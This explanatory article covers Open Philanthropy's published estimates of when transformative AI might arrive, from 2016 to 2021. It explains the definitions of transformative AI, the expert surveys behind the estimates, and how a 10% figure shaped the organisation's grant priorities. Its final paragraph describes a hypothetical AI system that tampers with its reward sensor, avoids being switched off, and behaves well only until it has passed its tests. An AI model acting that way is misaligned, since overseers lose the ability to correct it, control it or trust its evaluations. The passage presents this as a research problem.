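# Open Philanthropy's published AI timeline estimates, 2016 to 2021, and their use in its grant writeups

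## Open Philanthropy and what it meant by transformative AI

Open Philanthropy was an American organisation that advised very rich donors, mainly one couple, on where to give their money. From 2016 to 2021 it was the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI safety, and the organisation or its staff published three main estimates of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led it, put the chance of this happening within twenty years at 10% or more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its research analysts, circulated a draft report with a median of about 2050, meaning she thought the change as likely as not to happen by then. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance at about 50% by 2060 in a series of blog posts, *Most Important Century*. In some of its published grant writeups, Open Philanthropy gave a timeline, an estimate of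 how likely a given kind of AI is to exist by given dates, as a reason for the grant.

### The organisation and its choice of causes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and said in the announcement that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025). Other donors did not contribute significant amounts until later (a little over $100 million in 2024), so the AI grants of 2016 to 2021 were mostly recommendations on how to give away the couple's money.

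Open Philanthropy used the word "cause" to mean the field around one problem, such as preventing pandemics. The causes it ranked highest were its focus areas, and it committed to them for several years at a time. It compared causes on three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large funders. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to help make progress. The organisation picked its first focus areas, including risks from advanced AI, in 2015 and 2016.

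Timelines matter even though none of the three criteria is a date, because a problem that may arrive in fifteen years calls for different spending from one that may arrive in eighty. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote in its report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) that a working timeline was hard to produce but helped the organisation set priorities between its cause areas.

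The other relevant policy is hits-based giving, which Karnofsky (2016) described in *Hits-based giving*, published on 4 April. Open Philanthropy would accept many failed grants in exchange for a few enormous successes, and would even back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the good done in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability and added together. In Open Philanthropy's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

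Karnofsky drew some unusual rules from this. Staff would not insist on strong evidence before funding something, and they would not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. They recommended grants in internal documents, and other staff would "translate" the internal case into a public page only after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. So if a public page doesn't mention a reason, that is fairly weak evidence that the reason played no part in the decision.

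### The 2015 cause report

Open Philanthropy examined new causes in stages. The first was a "shallow investigation", which Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes as expert interviews and background reading to gain a basic understanding of the cause. Promising causes then received a longer study and sometimes a few exploratory grants.

Open Philanthropy completed the shallow stage of its research on AI in 2015. Its staff made no forecast of their own in the resulting cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They thought it plausible that "some time this century" people would develop systems able to do many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans do, but they called the timing highly uncertain. The report's most specific timeline came from surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines of roughly human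 ability within 10 to 40 years. The staff were more definite about neglectedness. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, and the field's two best-known institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

The staff noted in the report that a narrow AI that only analysed scientific papers and proposed experiments might change the world a great deal before anybody built a fully general one.

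Open Philanthropy later noted in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that a May 2016 post by Karnofsky had superseded the report. It also warned there that it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagree. It is unclear whether the 2016 post expressed an institutional view, because Karnofsky wrote "we" when defining transformative AI and "I" when giving the probability.

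### The two definitions of 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) started with a question from hits-based giving, which was how large an impact a cause could conceivably have. The largest changes he could find in history were the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, which both took place within the last 10,000 years or so and permanently altered civilisation. He thought AI might do something similar, so he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

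Karnofsky admitted that this short definition leaves a great deal to judgement. He therefore added a detailed one, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- The research condition: AI systems could do everything that human scientists would have to do, with no human help, to develop some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
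- The jobs condition: AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, or both.
- The AI-technology condition: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that itself consists mainly of AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition concerns only what systems could do, so a company could meet it in a laboratory before anything changed outside. The AI-technology condition requires actual change in the world. The research condition mixes capability and real-world change, because people can tell only in hindsight which technology to credit. The word "unaided" in the research condition clearly distinguishes such systems from the AI of 2016. Karnofsky thought it quite possible that human scientists would keep working with these systems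 and get faster results by doing so.

He also pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose a firm builds a system that could do most jobs at a human wage, but governments forbid anyone to use it. The system meets the jobs condition, but no transition follows. Or suppose AI speeds up research enormously, but only when working with human scientists. A transition might well follow, but the system fails the research condition because it needed help, and arguably the AI-technology condition too, because some other invention changed the world. Karnofsky expected such mismatches to be uncommon and thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one. He used the detailed definition where his forecast needed precision, so the 2016 probability is partly about capabilities.

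### Superintelligence, AGI and high-level machine intelligence

The older terms for powerful AI all compare it with human minds. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at thinking in practically every domain. Karnofsky used Wikipedia's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, is AI that could work in most professions at least as well as an ordinary person.

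Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be, for the most part, the least restrictive of the four terms. A system that fits any of the older terms would probably meet the jobs condition, but it might not, partly because the survey definition sets no limit on cost. A machine that matched typical workers in most professions at a thousand times their wages would count as high-level machine intelligence but fail the jobs condition.

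Karnofsky gave three cases of AI that could be transformative without being generally intelligent. In the first, AI systems read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, or technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the second, they speed up only a few very important areas of science and remain limited elsewhere. In the third, AI greatly improves surveillance, for instance by removing most of the labour of interpreting huge amounts of data. He said that whether the surveillance case would count as transformative would depend on the details.

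He included such cases in the definition for two reasons. Their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. They also affected his forecast, because he believed there were many paths to transformative AI and that some did not involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. If nearly every AGI would be transformative and some transformative systems would not be AGI, a consistent forecaster should give transformative AI at least about as high a probability as AGI by any given date.

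### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser, also on the staff, reported that most people who met the definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstood it, tending to imagine something too small. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, he put part of the blame on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. This is in slight tension with Karnofsky's example of the AI scientist, where a speed-up of science like that of the Scientific Revolution might be enough. By the stated year, Muehlhauser explained, such an impact might be more or less locked in, but the upheaval itself could come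 later.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, also found Karnofsky's definition somewhat ambiguous, along with the three other published definitions they compared. They could not tell what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. They still preferred the term "transformative AI" to "AGI" because AI could have extreme effects without resembling a human mind. They proposed separating three levels of transformation: lasting change in a single domain, as nuclear weapons brought to warfare; change across many sectors, as with electricity; and change like the agricultural or Industrial Revolution, which is the only level that Karnofsky's wording fits.

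### Cotra's growth definition of 2020

Cotra's 2020 draft kept the comparison with the Industrial Revolution but put a number on it. Growth in the world economy rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. The world economy was growing at 2 to 3% a year, so the threshold is roughly 20 to 30%. At 20%, an economy doubles in a little under four years. Cotra gave rounder figures in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), where she described the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

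Cotra told Filan that she saw transformative AI as slightly broader than AGI. She said a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as fast and as cheaply would qualify, and a model somewhat less capable overall might too. She explained that the organisation defined the term by impact so that it could discuss what might go very well or very badly without first settling whether the AI would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. She conceded that the definition is not very concrete. As a proxy, she forecast the date when somebody could afford the computation to train one sufficiently capable model.

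The growth definition and the detailed definition of 2016 can classify the same system differently. For example, AI might be able to do, at human cost, the work that earned 55% of the world's wages in 2016, and everyone who could profit from it might use it. World growth might then rise from 3% to 9% a year but go no higher, because building sites, power plants and clinical trials cannot go any faster. This AI would meet the jobs condition of 2016, though it would not be AGI, since there would still be much human work it could not do. But growth would be well short of the 20% in Cotra's definition. A surveillance technology that permanently changed politics while the economy kept growing at 3% would also fall short of Cotra's definition, but it could satisfy the AI-technology condition of 2016.

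Both definitions now go by the same name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, traces the term to Karnofsky and notes that forecasters often replace the original wording with tenfold growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive labour. For most kinds of AI, the growth test looks harder to pass. The same person could therefore consistently give an earlier date for the 2016 definition than for the 2020 one, and this may explain some of the difference between the published estimates.

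### How to read a timeline

A probability by a date, such as 30% by 2040, is the chance that the event happens at any time up to that date, so it cannot fall as the date moves later. The median year is where that chance reaches 50%. A median of 2050 is not a prediction that the event will happen in 2050, and it does not show how widely the forecaster has spread the probability across other years. Two people can share a median of 2050 while one gives 3% by 2036 and the other 25%, and that difference may matter more than the shared median to a funder deciding what to support this year. A lower bound, such as "at least 10%", is a weaker claim than an estimate of 10%, because someone whose actual figure is 40% can assert it truthfully. "At least 10% by 2036" and "a median of 2050" are therefore compatible, and moving from one statement to the other does not necessarily mean a change of mind.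 The time left before a fixed date also shrinks even if the forecast stays the same. The year 2036 was twenty years away when Karnofsky wrote his post and fifteen when Cotra spoke to Filan.

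## The 2016 estimate: at least 10% within twenty years

Karnofsky published his estimate on 6 May 2016. He saw a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within the next twenty years, meaning that he believed the probability was at least 10%. He was fairly, though not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. He described this confidence as "moderate robustness" for the 10% figure and "high robustness" for the 1% figure.

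Both figures, 10% and 1%, are lower bounds. Karnofsky set no upper bound, and he gave even his best guess as 10% or more. He did not name a year in which he expected transformative AI to arrive. Events can hardly prove him wrong. If 2036 ends without transformative AI, a 10% estimate would have given that outcome a 90% chance. An investigation that came out at 6% would contradict the 10% bound but not the 1% bound.

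In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2036. He fixed the date so that the organisation would not keep saying "twenty years". He thought the estimate still looked plausible.

### How late the median could be

Karnofsky did not say how he would spread the probability over the years. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same in every year in which transformative AI has not yet arrived. If that yearly chance is p, the chance of going twenty years without transformative AI is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives a p of about 0.53%. At that rate, (1 − p)^n falls to one half when n is about 132, so the median arrival date is near 2148. The same assumption gives a 59% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century to arrive. In a second Open Philanthropy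 post the same month, Karnofsky called transformative AI "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

Karnofsky's median cannot be worked out from what he published in 2016. He probably did not have a constant yearly chance in mind, since he thought the field was growing quickly. If the chance is instead 10% by 2036 and then 4% in each later year that begins without transformative AI, the median is about 2050, almost a century earlier than under a constant yearly chance that also reaches 10% by 2036. "At least 10%" also allows a constant yearly chance that adds up to 40% over twenty years, which gives a median of about 2043. The 1% bound, taken alone and spread evenly over twenty years, gives a median almost 1,400 years away.

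### Surveys of researchers

Karnofsky began his case with expert surveys because he thought many readers would expect them to be the most useful evidence, but he put much more weight on the discussions with technical advisors that he described later in the post.

For the surveys, he relied on a review of timelines by his colleague Muehlhauser, who had followed the small field of AI forecasting since 2011. Muehlhauser found fault with nearly every survey because its respondents were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not selected by an objective criterion. The one exception was TOP100, a group within a larger survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The group consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them by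 what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and they answered as follows.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The 10% year falls before 2036 whether one uses the median or the mean. Karnofsky regarded transformative AI as mostly the less demanding standard, so he could count these dates as support for his estimate. The medians support it more strongly than the means. A straight line between the 10% and 50% years gives a chance of about 28% by 2036 using the medians, but only about 12% using the means.

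Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, a condition that Karnofsky's claim lacks. Their dates therefore did not account for the possibility that a war or an economic collapse would stop AI research. Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of the averages. This matters little at the 10% level, where only two of the survey's 170 respondents chose "never", but 28 did so at the 90% level.

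Another criticism, made in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), is that the largest group in the survey was 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, who were also the most likely to reply. Karnofsky had avoided this problem by using only the TOP100 group. Including the others would have made little difference to him, because the median 10% year was between 2020 and 2024 in all four groups.

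Karnofsky believed that most people who answered such surveys did so more or less off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates could be too early, because people who engage with the question at all may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may extrapolate from decades when the field had little money and few researchers. He thought the problems in both directions were serious enough to undermine any reliance on the data.

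Muehlhauser also suspected that when people have no idea when a technology will arrive, they may just say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner feels rash and anything later feels overconfident. He looked at a chart of past forecasts and judged by eye that the median had moved later by about one year per calendar year. If the dates come from this habit, they contain little information about AI, and a better sample of experts would not help.

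### Computers that match the brain

The other public evidence came from trends in computing. Forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain does and then work out when that much will be affordable. Muehlhauser collected several such estimates. One, based on an approach he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, implied that computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. Estimates from a workshop on copying brains in software implied that AI might compete with a human earning $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055, and another estimate gave a range of 2042 to 2087.

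Karnofsky concluded from this only that computers might already match the brain's raw processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within twenty years. A shortage of hardware would therefore not clearly rule out transformative AI by 2036, which removes one possible reason for a low probability. But having powerful enough hardware is little evidence that anyone would know how to program it. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. He remarked that computers had probably had the power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that survives on its own outdoors.

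Karnofsky would normally have given a trend more weight than this. In a footnote preserved in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the post, he cited a study of thousands of past technology forecasts in which quantitative trend analysis had the highest success rate. That advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysts corrected for technology type and time frame.

Muehlhauser warned against treating the surveys and the computing trends as independent evidence, because Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had publicised their hardware extrapolations for years and many of the experts may have taken their dates from them. He summarised what anyone knew about timelines as "very little". His 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's published version of the review,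 he explained that if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he might easily say 15 to 90 years. He also wrote that he confidently expected no such AI within ten years, though dividing the remaining 30% evenly between the two ends would give that period a probability of about 15%. He may have put most of the remainder at the late end.

### What deep learning changed

Karnofsky's main argument starts from a disagreement about how AI research makes progress. Many of the people he spoke to assumed each human skill would need its own method, so a program for reading scientific papers would work differently from one for designing experiments. Others thought a few general methods might cover a huge range of skills, perhaps because the brain reuses a small number of algorithms. If the first group is right, transformative AI needs a great many separate discoveries, and twenty years seems short.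 Karnofsky thought neither neuroscience nor AI research had settled the question.

Most earlier progress in AI had come from specialised methods. Deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data, had begun to look like an exception. Dewey compiled the examples for the post, choosing results that had impressed or surprised academic researchers, as far as the advisors could judge. This criterion ruled out self-driving cars and the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

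- In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs, and an error means that the right label is missing from a program's five best guesses. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, against 5.1% for a trained human.
- On a standard test of speech transcription, the error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015.
- AlphaGo, a Go program that relied heavily on deep learning, beat the top player Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016.
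- A single learning method reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games without special tuning for each game.

The Atari result is the most relevant of these to generality, but the researchers had trained a separate copy of the system for each game. Karnofsky noted in a footnote that one copy that could play them all would have been far more impressive. The image programs also did badly on pictures very unlike the contest photographs. Karnofsky conceded that deep learning's newer uses, such as describing images in sentences, had not often reached human level.

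He therefore concluded only that there was a "live possibility" that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, would be enough for transformative AI. He turned to his advisors for a probability.

### The list of core open problems

The technical advisors Karnofsky consulted most were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford. For several months they had been writing a document on "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that humans can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy held a meeting at its offices with the three and three other early-career researchers, and all six then worked on the document together. It was unpublished when Karnofsky wrote, and he let them decide whether to release it.

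Karnofsky reported his conclusions from these discussions but did not list the problems. It was not clear to him that the list was long. Many of the problems might share solutions, and extensions of deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the human brain. He acknowledged that some problems, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically, and that the participants might have overlooked many others. Taken together, the participants' personal estimates implied a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

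The advisors' views are the only evidence in the post that directly yields the published number for transformative AI. The surveys concerned a different kind of AI, the hardware trends concerned computing power, and the deep learning results came with no probabilities. Karnofsky called the advisors' views his best available approximation of what maximally informed people would think.

He compared AI with two other technologies to show that he did not assign 10% lightly. He estimated a 5% chance or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same for a very effective drug against many kinds of cancer. Both estimates excluded cases in which AI itself brought about the advance. He could name several difficult steps for the meat, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval, but no such steps for AI.

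The comparison may be too favorable to AI. People can list the obstacles to cultured meat because they know fairly well what the product has to be and how a factory would make it. Nobody in 2016 had a comparable plan for transformative AI, so a short list of obstacles could mean either that few existed or that researchers were too far from building it to identify them. Karnofsky acknowledges this in his remark about overlooked problems, but it is hard to tell how much he lowered his estimate because of it.

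### Past false alarms

Some people told Karnofsky to heavily discount the views of AI researchers because their predecessors had so often been wrong. To check this, Muehlhauser tracked down the original sources of many old predictions and found plenty of excessive optimism between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

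Early AI forecasts were less embarrassing than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% expected it to take more than fifty. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, narrow programs that imitate a specialist's decisions.

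Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one period of overestimation, but little sign of it afterwards. He still discounted researchers' claims somewhat because he expected researchers to be overenthusiastic about their field.

This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years, but a weaker answer to Karnofsky's own admission that there is a substantial chance he and his colleagues would have believed the forecasts of the 1960s. His method in 2016 was to have long conversations with talented researchers who were excited about a new technique, and in 1962 that method might well have led him to Good's date. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI compelling if he had read it at the time, but he was not sure he would have bothered to read it. Karnofsky's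 "at least 10%" is a much weaker claim than the forecasts that failed, though.

The wider history of forecasting didn't offer much reassurance either. Karnofsky wrote later in 2016 that past futurists had been accurate enough for him not to consider long-range forecasting futile, and that Open Philanthropy hoped to publish more on the subject. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much from past exercises, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score.

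### The burden of proof

A sceptic can also say that transformative AI would be so extreme that forecasting it requires exceptionally strong evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed. He first replied that the agricultural and industrial revolutions show that such transitions happen, and that each sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely. These precedents refute the idea that transformative AI is too extreme to consider, but two transitions in 10,000 years imply only a 0.4% chance in a twenty-year period. The rest of the 10% has to come from the argument that innovation has sped up.

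Karnofsky's second reply is stronger. The surveys implied a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence well within 200 years, and he had met very few people who thought transformative AI highly unlikely in the next few centuries. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 90% over 200 years gives about 21% over the first twenty. So a sceptic who accepts the long-run figure but rejects 10% by 2036 has to believe that the chance is much lower now than it will be later. That belief is reasonable, because a technology may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, but it needs its own argument. The disagreement is then about how close the missing discoveries are, and Karnofsky relied on the list of core open problems to answer that.

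### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had long objected to Pascal's mugging, a kind of argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. The name comes from a story about a stranger who demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that, however little you believe him, the expected value favours paying. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an essay from later in 2016, Karnofsky recalled that many supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had seemed to him to argue this way about AI. He later found that key people at the institute did not argue this way, and that they expected to give positive arguments for probabilities such as "at least 1%" or "at least 10%", the two figures in his own post.

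He thought his estimate differed from Pascal's mugging in several ways. He had put a great deal of effort into investigating the question. He also felt able to distinguish between probabilities in the range of 10%, and offered his 5% estimate for cultured meat as an example. Finally, he thought it very unlikely that his best guess could fall below 10% without new information or at least six to twelve months of further work.

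He said the investigation could have led him to a much lower probability, most importantly if the advisors' list of problems had been larger and more diverse, or if the advisors had given different odds. Less importantly, he would also have thought quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% year much later, or if trends had made it clear that computers were still several decades from matching the brain.

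This is a good answer to the charge, because a mugger's argument works whatever the evidence is. But in one passage of the post he comes close to the reasoning he rejected. He wrote that a probability below 10% would have "no solid justification" that he could identify, shortly after writing that there was no solid basis for estimating the probability at all. Without the advisors' numbers, that would amount to accepting 10% because nobody can show it is too high.

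### What outsiders could not check

Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could verify only part of his case. He thought an interested person could repeat the work on surveys and trends, and could check the deep learning results with some technical help, but he did not think the surveys and trends alone would justify his view. The decisive part came from many undocumented conversations. He wrote that even if he had published the core open problems, readers would struggle to judge whether the advisors had chosen them well. The only remedy he could think of was for readers to become technical experts or to form their own relationships of trust with people who were.

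His own trusted contacts, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible. Many in the movement were already worried about AI. He acknowledged that the three were fairly junior and not a representative sample, but said they were at the cutting edge of the field and that he knew of no other group having such detailed discussions. Still, because they shared a movement, a generation and a favourite technique, they may also have shared the same mistakes.

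In the second post of May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that his team might be in an "echo chamber". To get outside it, the staff had asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well to talk with them, trying especially to reach critics, and 25 of these conversations had taken place. Open Philanthropy reported fewer strong sceptics than expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and most who did talk had not spent much time on the risks of AI. The conversations were often short and covered the organisation's plans as well as its views. Karnofsky said he had seen few signs that his conclusions were "clearly unreasonable", which is a weak test of a probability estimate.

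In the later essay he also considered whether a changing social circle had altered his opinions, and thought it had, though only in a relatively minor way. The essay dates his change of mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive to 2015, when he was also coming to trust the effective altruism community more. A footnote to the May post discloses a small financial connection to the industry through Good Ventures, which had invested in Vicarious, one of the AI companies he listed as evidence of the field's growth.

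*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) provides a partial check from outside Karnofsky's circle. It reports forecasts from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted for having published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Those asked about the full automation of labour gave it, on average, a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. This is close to the constant-chance example, and full automation goes well beyond Karnofsky's jobs condition, so the advisors' 10% was not eccentric. Most participants, however, were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave much earlier dates. It is hard to see why that should come so much sooner than full automation. The gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question, which fits Karnofsky's fear that people answer such surveys off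 the cuff.

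## How a 10% chance became a reason to fund

Karnofsky thought a hits-based funder should act on a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. He explained why in his second post of May 2016, *The Philanthropic Opportunity*, where Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year.

### The four premises

The post follows the organisation's three criteria for causes. The argument is easier to examine as four premises, with importance split into a probability and the stakes:

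1. There is at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.
2. Misuse of such AI, or an accident with it, could cause a global catastrophe. No other development that is about as likely on a similar timescale has such a gap between its best and worst outcomes.
3. Few people, and almost no large funders, are working to reduce these risks.
4. People can do useful work now that will make the risks smaller later.

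Karnofsky concluded that AI was an outstanding opportunity for a funder willing to take large risks.

Karnofsky had two kinds of catastrophe in mind. One was misuse, in which an authoritarian government or a terrorist group gets hold of immensely powerful technology that AI helped to develop. The other was an accident, in which a capable and autonomous system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, though he had heard very different opinions.

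The second premise therefore contains another probability, for which Karnofsky gave no figure. If, for illustration, transformative AI would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years would be at least 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, and a funder could hope to remove only part of that. The argument works only if the possible loss is enormous, and Karnofsky thought the damage from misuse could be "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent.

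Karnofsky was fairly confident that AI risk was neglected. Elon Musk, the main funder of the Future of Life Institute's grants, had turned most of his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He had been less sure a year earlier. In Open Philanthropy's essay on how his views had changed, he recalled worrying that the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, along with Musk's gift, meant the problem was no longer neglected just as he became convinced of it. In the May post, he still listed the possibility that well-funded AI laboratories would do all the relevant work.

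### Why twenty years is urgent

Karnofsky called a twenty-year window "urgent" from a philanthropist's perspective. He thought many past successes in philanthropy had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when the money mainly helped organisations and fields to grow. In a 2018 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the wait was usually five to twenty years. If a grant takes fifteen years to have an effect and the event may come in twenty, the funder has about five years to make the grant.

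The doctoral fellowships Open Philanthropy was planning in 2017 are a good example. A student who started in 2018 might finish in 2023, become a professor, and have their first doctoral students graduate around 2030. If the funder waited until 2026 to begin, only one generation of researchers would have graduated by 2036.

The reasoning that favors starting early also favors work that produces results quickly. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the twenty years, a grant that needs fifteen years to produce results will be in time for only about a quarter of the cases in which AI arrives within that period.

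It also conflicts with caution. Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this cause. For example, publicity about the risks could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. He wanted a lot of advice before committing to major grants, and warned that the organisation might not give large amounts for a long time.

### What the number changed

In the first post, Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% estimate AI would "probably" still have been a focus area, but that his view of timelines was important to ranking it as highly as he did. In the second, he wrote a little more firmly that if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years had been negligible, he would still have thought the cause important enough to be a focus area, but would not have given it the same priority that year.

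So the probability affected how high AI ranked more than whether it was on the list. Karnofsky compared his view only with a negligible chance. He did not say what he would have done at 3% or 5%, which makes it hard to tell how much depended on the figure being 10%.

The priority consisted mostly of staff time. Senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy in 2016, and Karnofsky wrote that the organisation was betting more of it on AI than on its other focus areas. Its annual plan, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, assigned Dewey to AI full-time and promised significant time from Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead. The plan set a target of at least $10 million in grants each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but no such target for AI.

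In 2016, AI was a top priority for Open Philanthropy but received the least money of four focus areas. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reports about $11 million in recommended AI grants, compared with a little over $21 million for biosecurity, about $20 million for criminal justice reform and about $15 million for farm animal welfare. His *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports about $40 million for AI, more than for any of the other three, though $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI.

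Some independent evidence supports Karnofsky's account of what moved him. By early 2015 he already believed that AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals, but he was unsure how AI compared with other causes. He changed his mind about timelines during that year, when Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants and hired Dewey to survey the field. He wrote that these developments together made the cause more appealing, so the timeline was one influence among several. Open Philanthropy later said it had started funding the work partly because it thought AI could be transformative, a reason that concerns the stakes more than the timing.

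### Would early work still be relevant?

Karnofsky's biggest reservation about the cause had long been whether early work on it would be useful. He had put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before anyone built transformative AI that current technical work would probably be irrelevant to it. For example, a researcher who spent the 1980s making expert systems safer would probably have produced little that applies to deep learning.

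The 10% estimate weakened this objection, which is strongest if transformative AI is fifty or a hundred years away. If the technology arrives within twenty years, its designers are more likely to use methods descended from those of 2016. Karnofsky needed only to think that such an early arrival was likely enough, and important enough, to prepare for. He could then ask whether early work would be relevant in that case.

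The objection still has some force, and Karnofsky claimed only that it carried "substantially less weight" in the short-timeline scenario. In his account of how transformative AI could arrive so soon, researchers might first need one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning. Any of these could make earlier safety work obsolete.

His other answer did not depend on timelines. Conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was substantial work worth doing however long transformative AI took. One problem he described involved reinforcement learning systems, which learn to behave in whatever way earns them the most reward, such as the score in a video game. A system that acted in the real world and was good enough at learning could instead tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set the reading permanently to the maximum, and avoid being switched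 off. That would be a formally correct solution to the problem it was given. The behaviour might also appear only once the system was sophisticated and had a lot of real-world data, so the system could pass every test beforehand.

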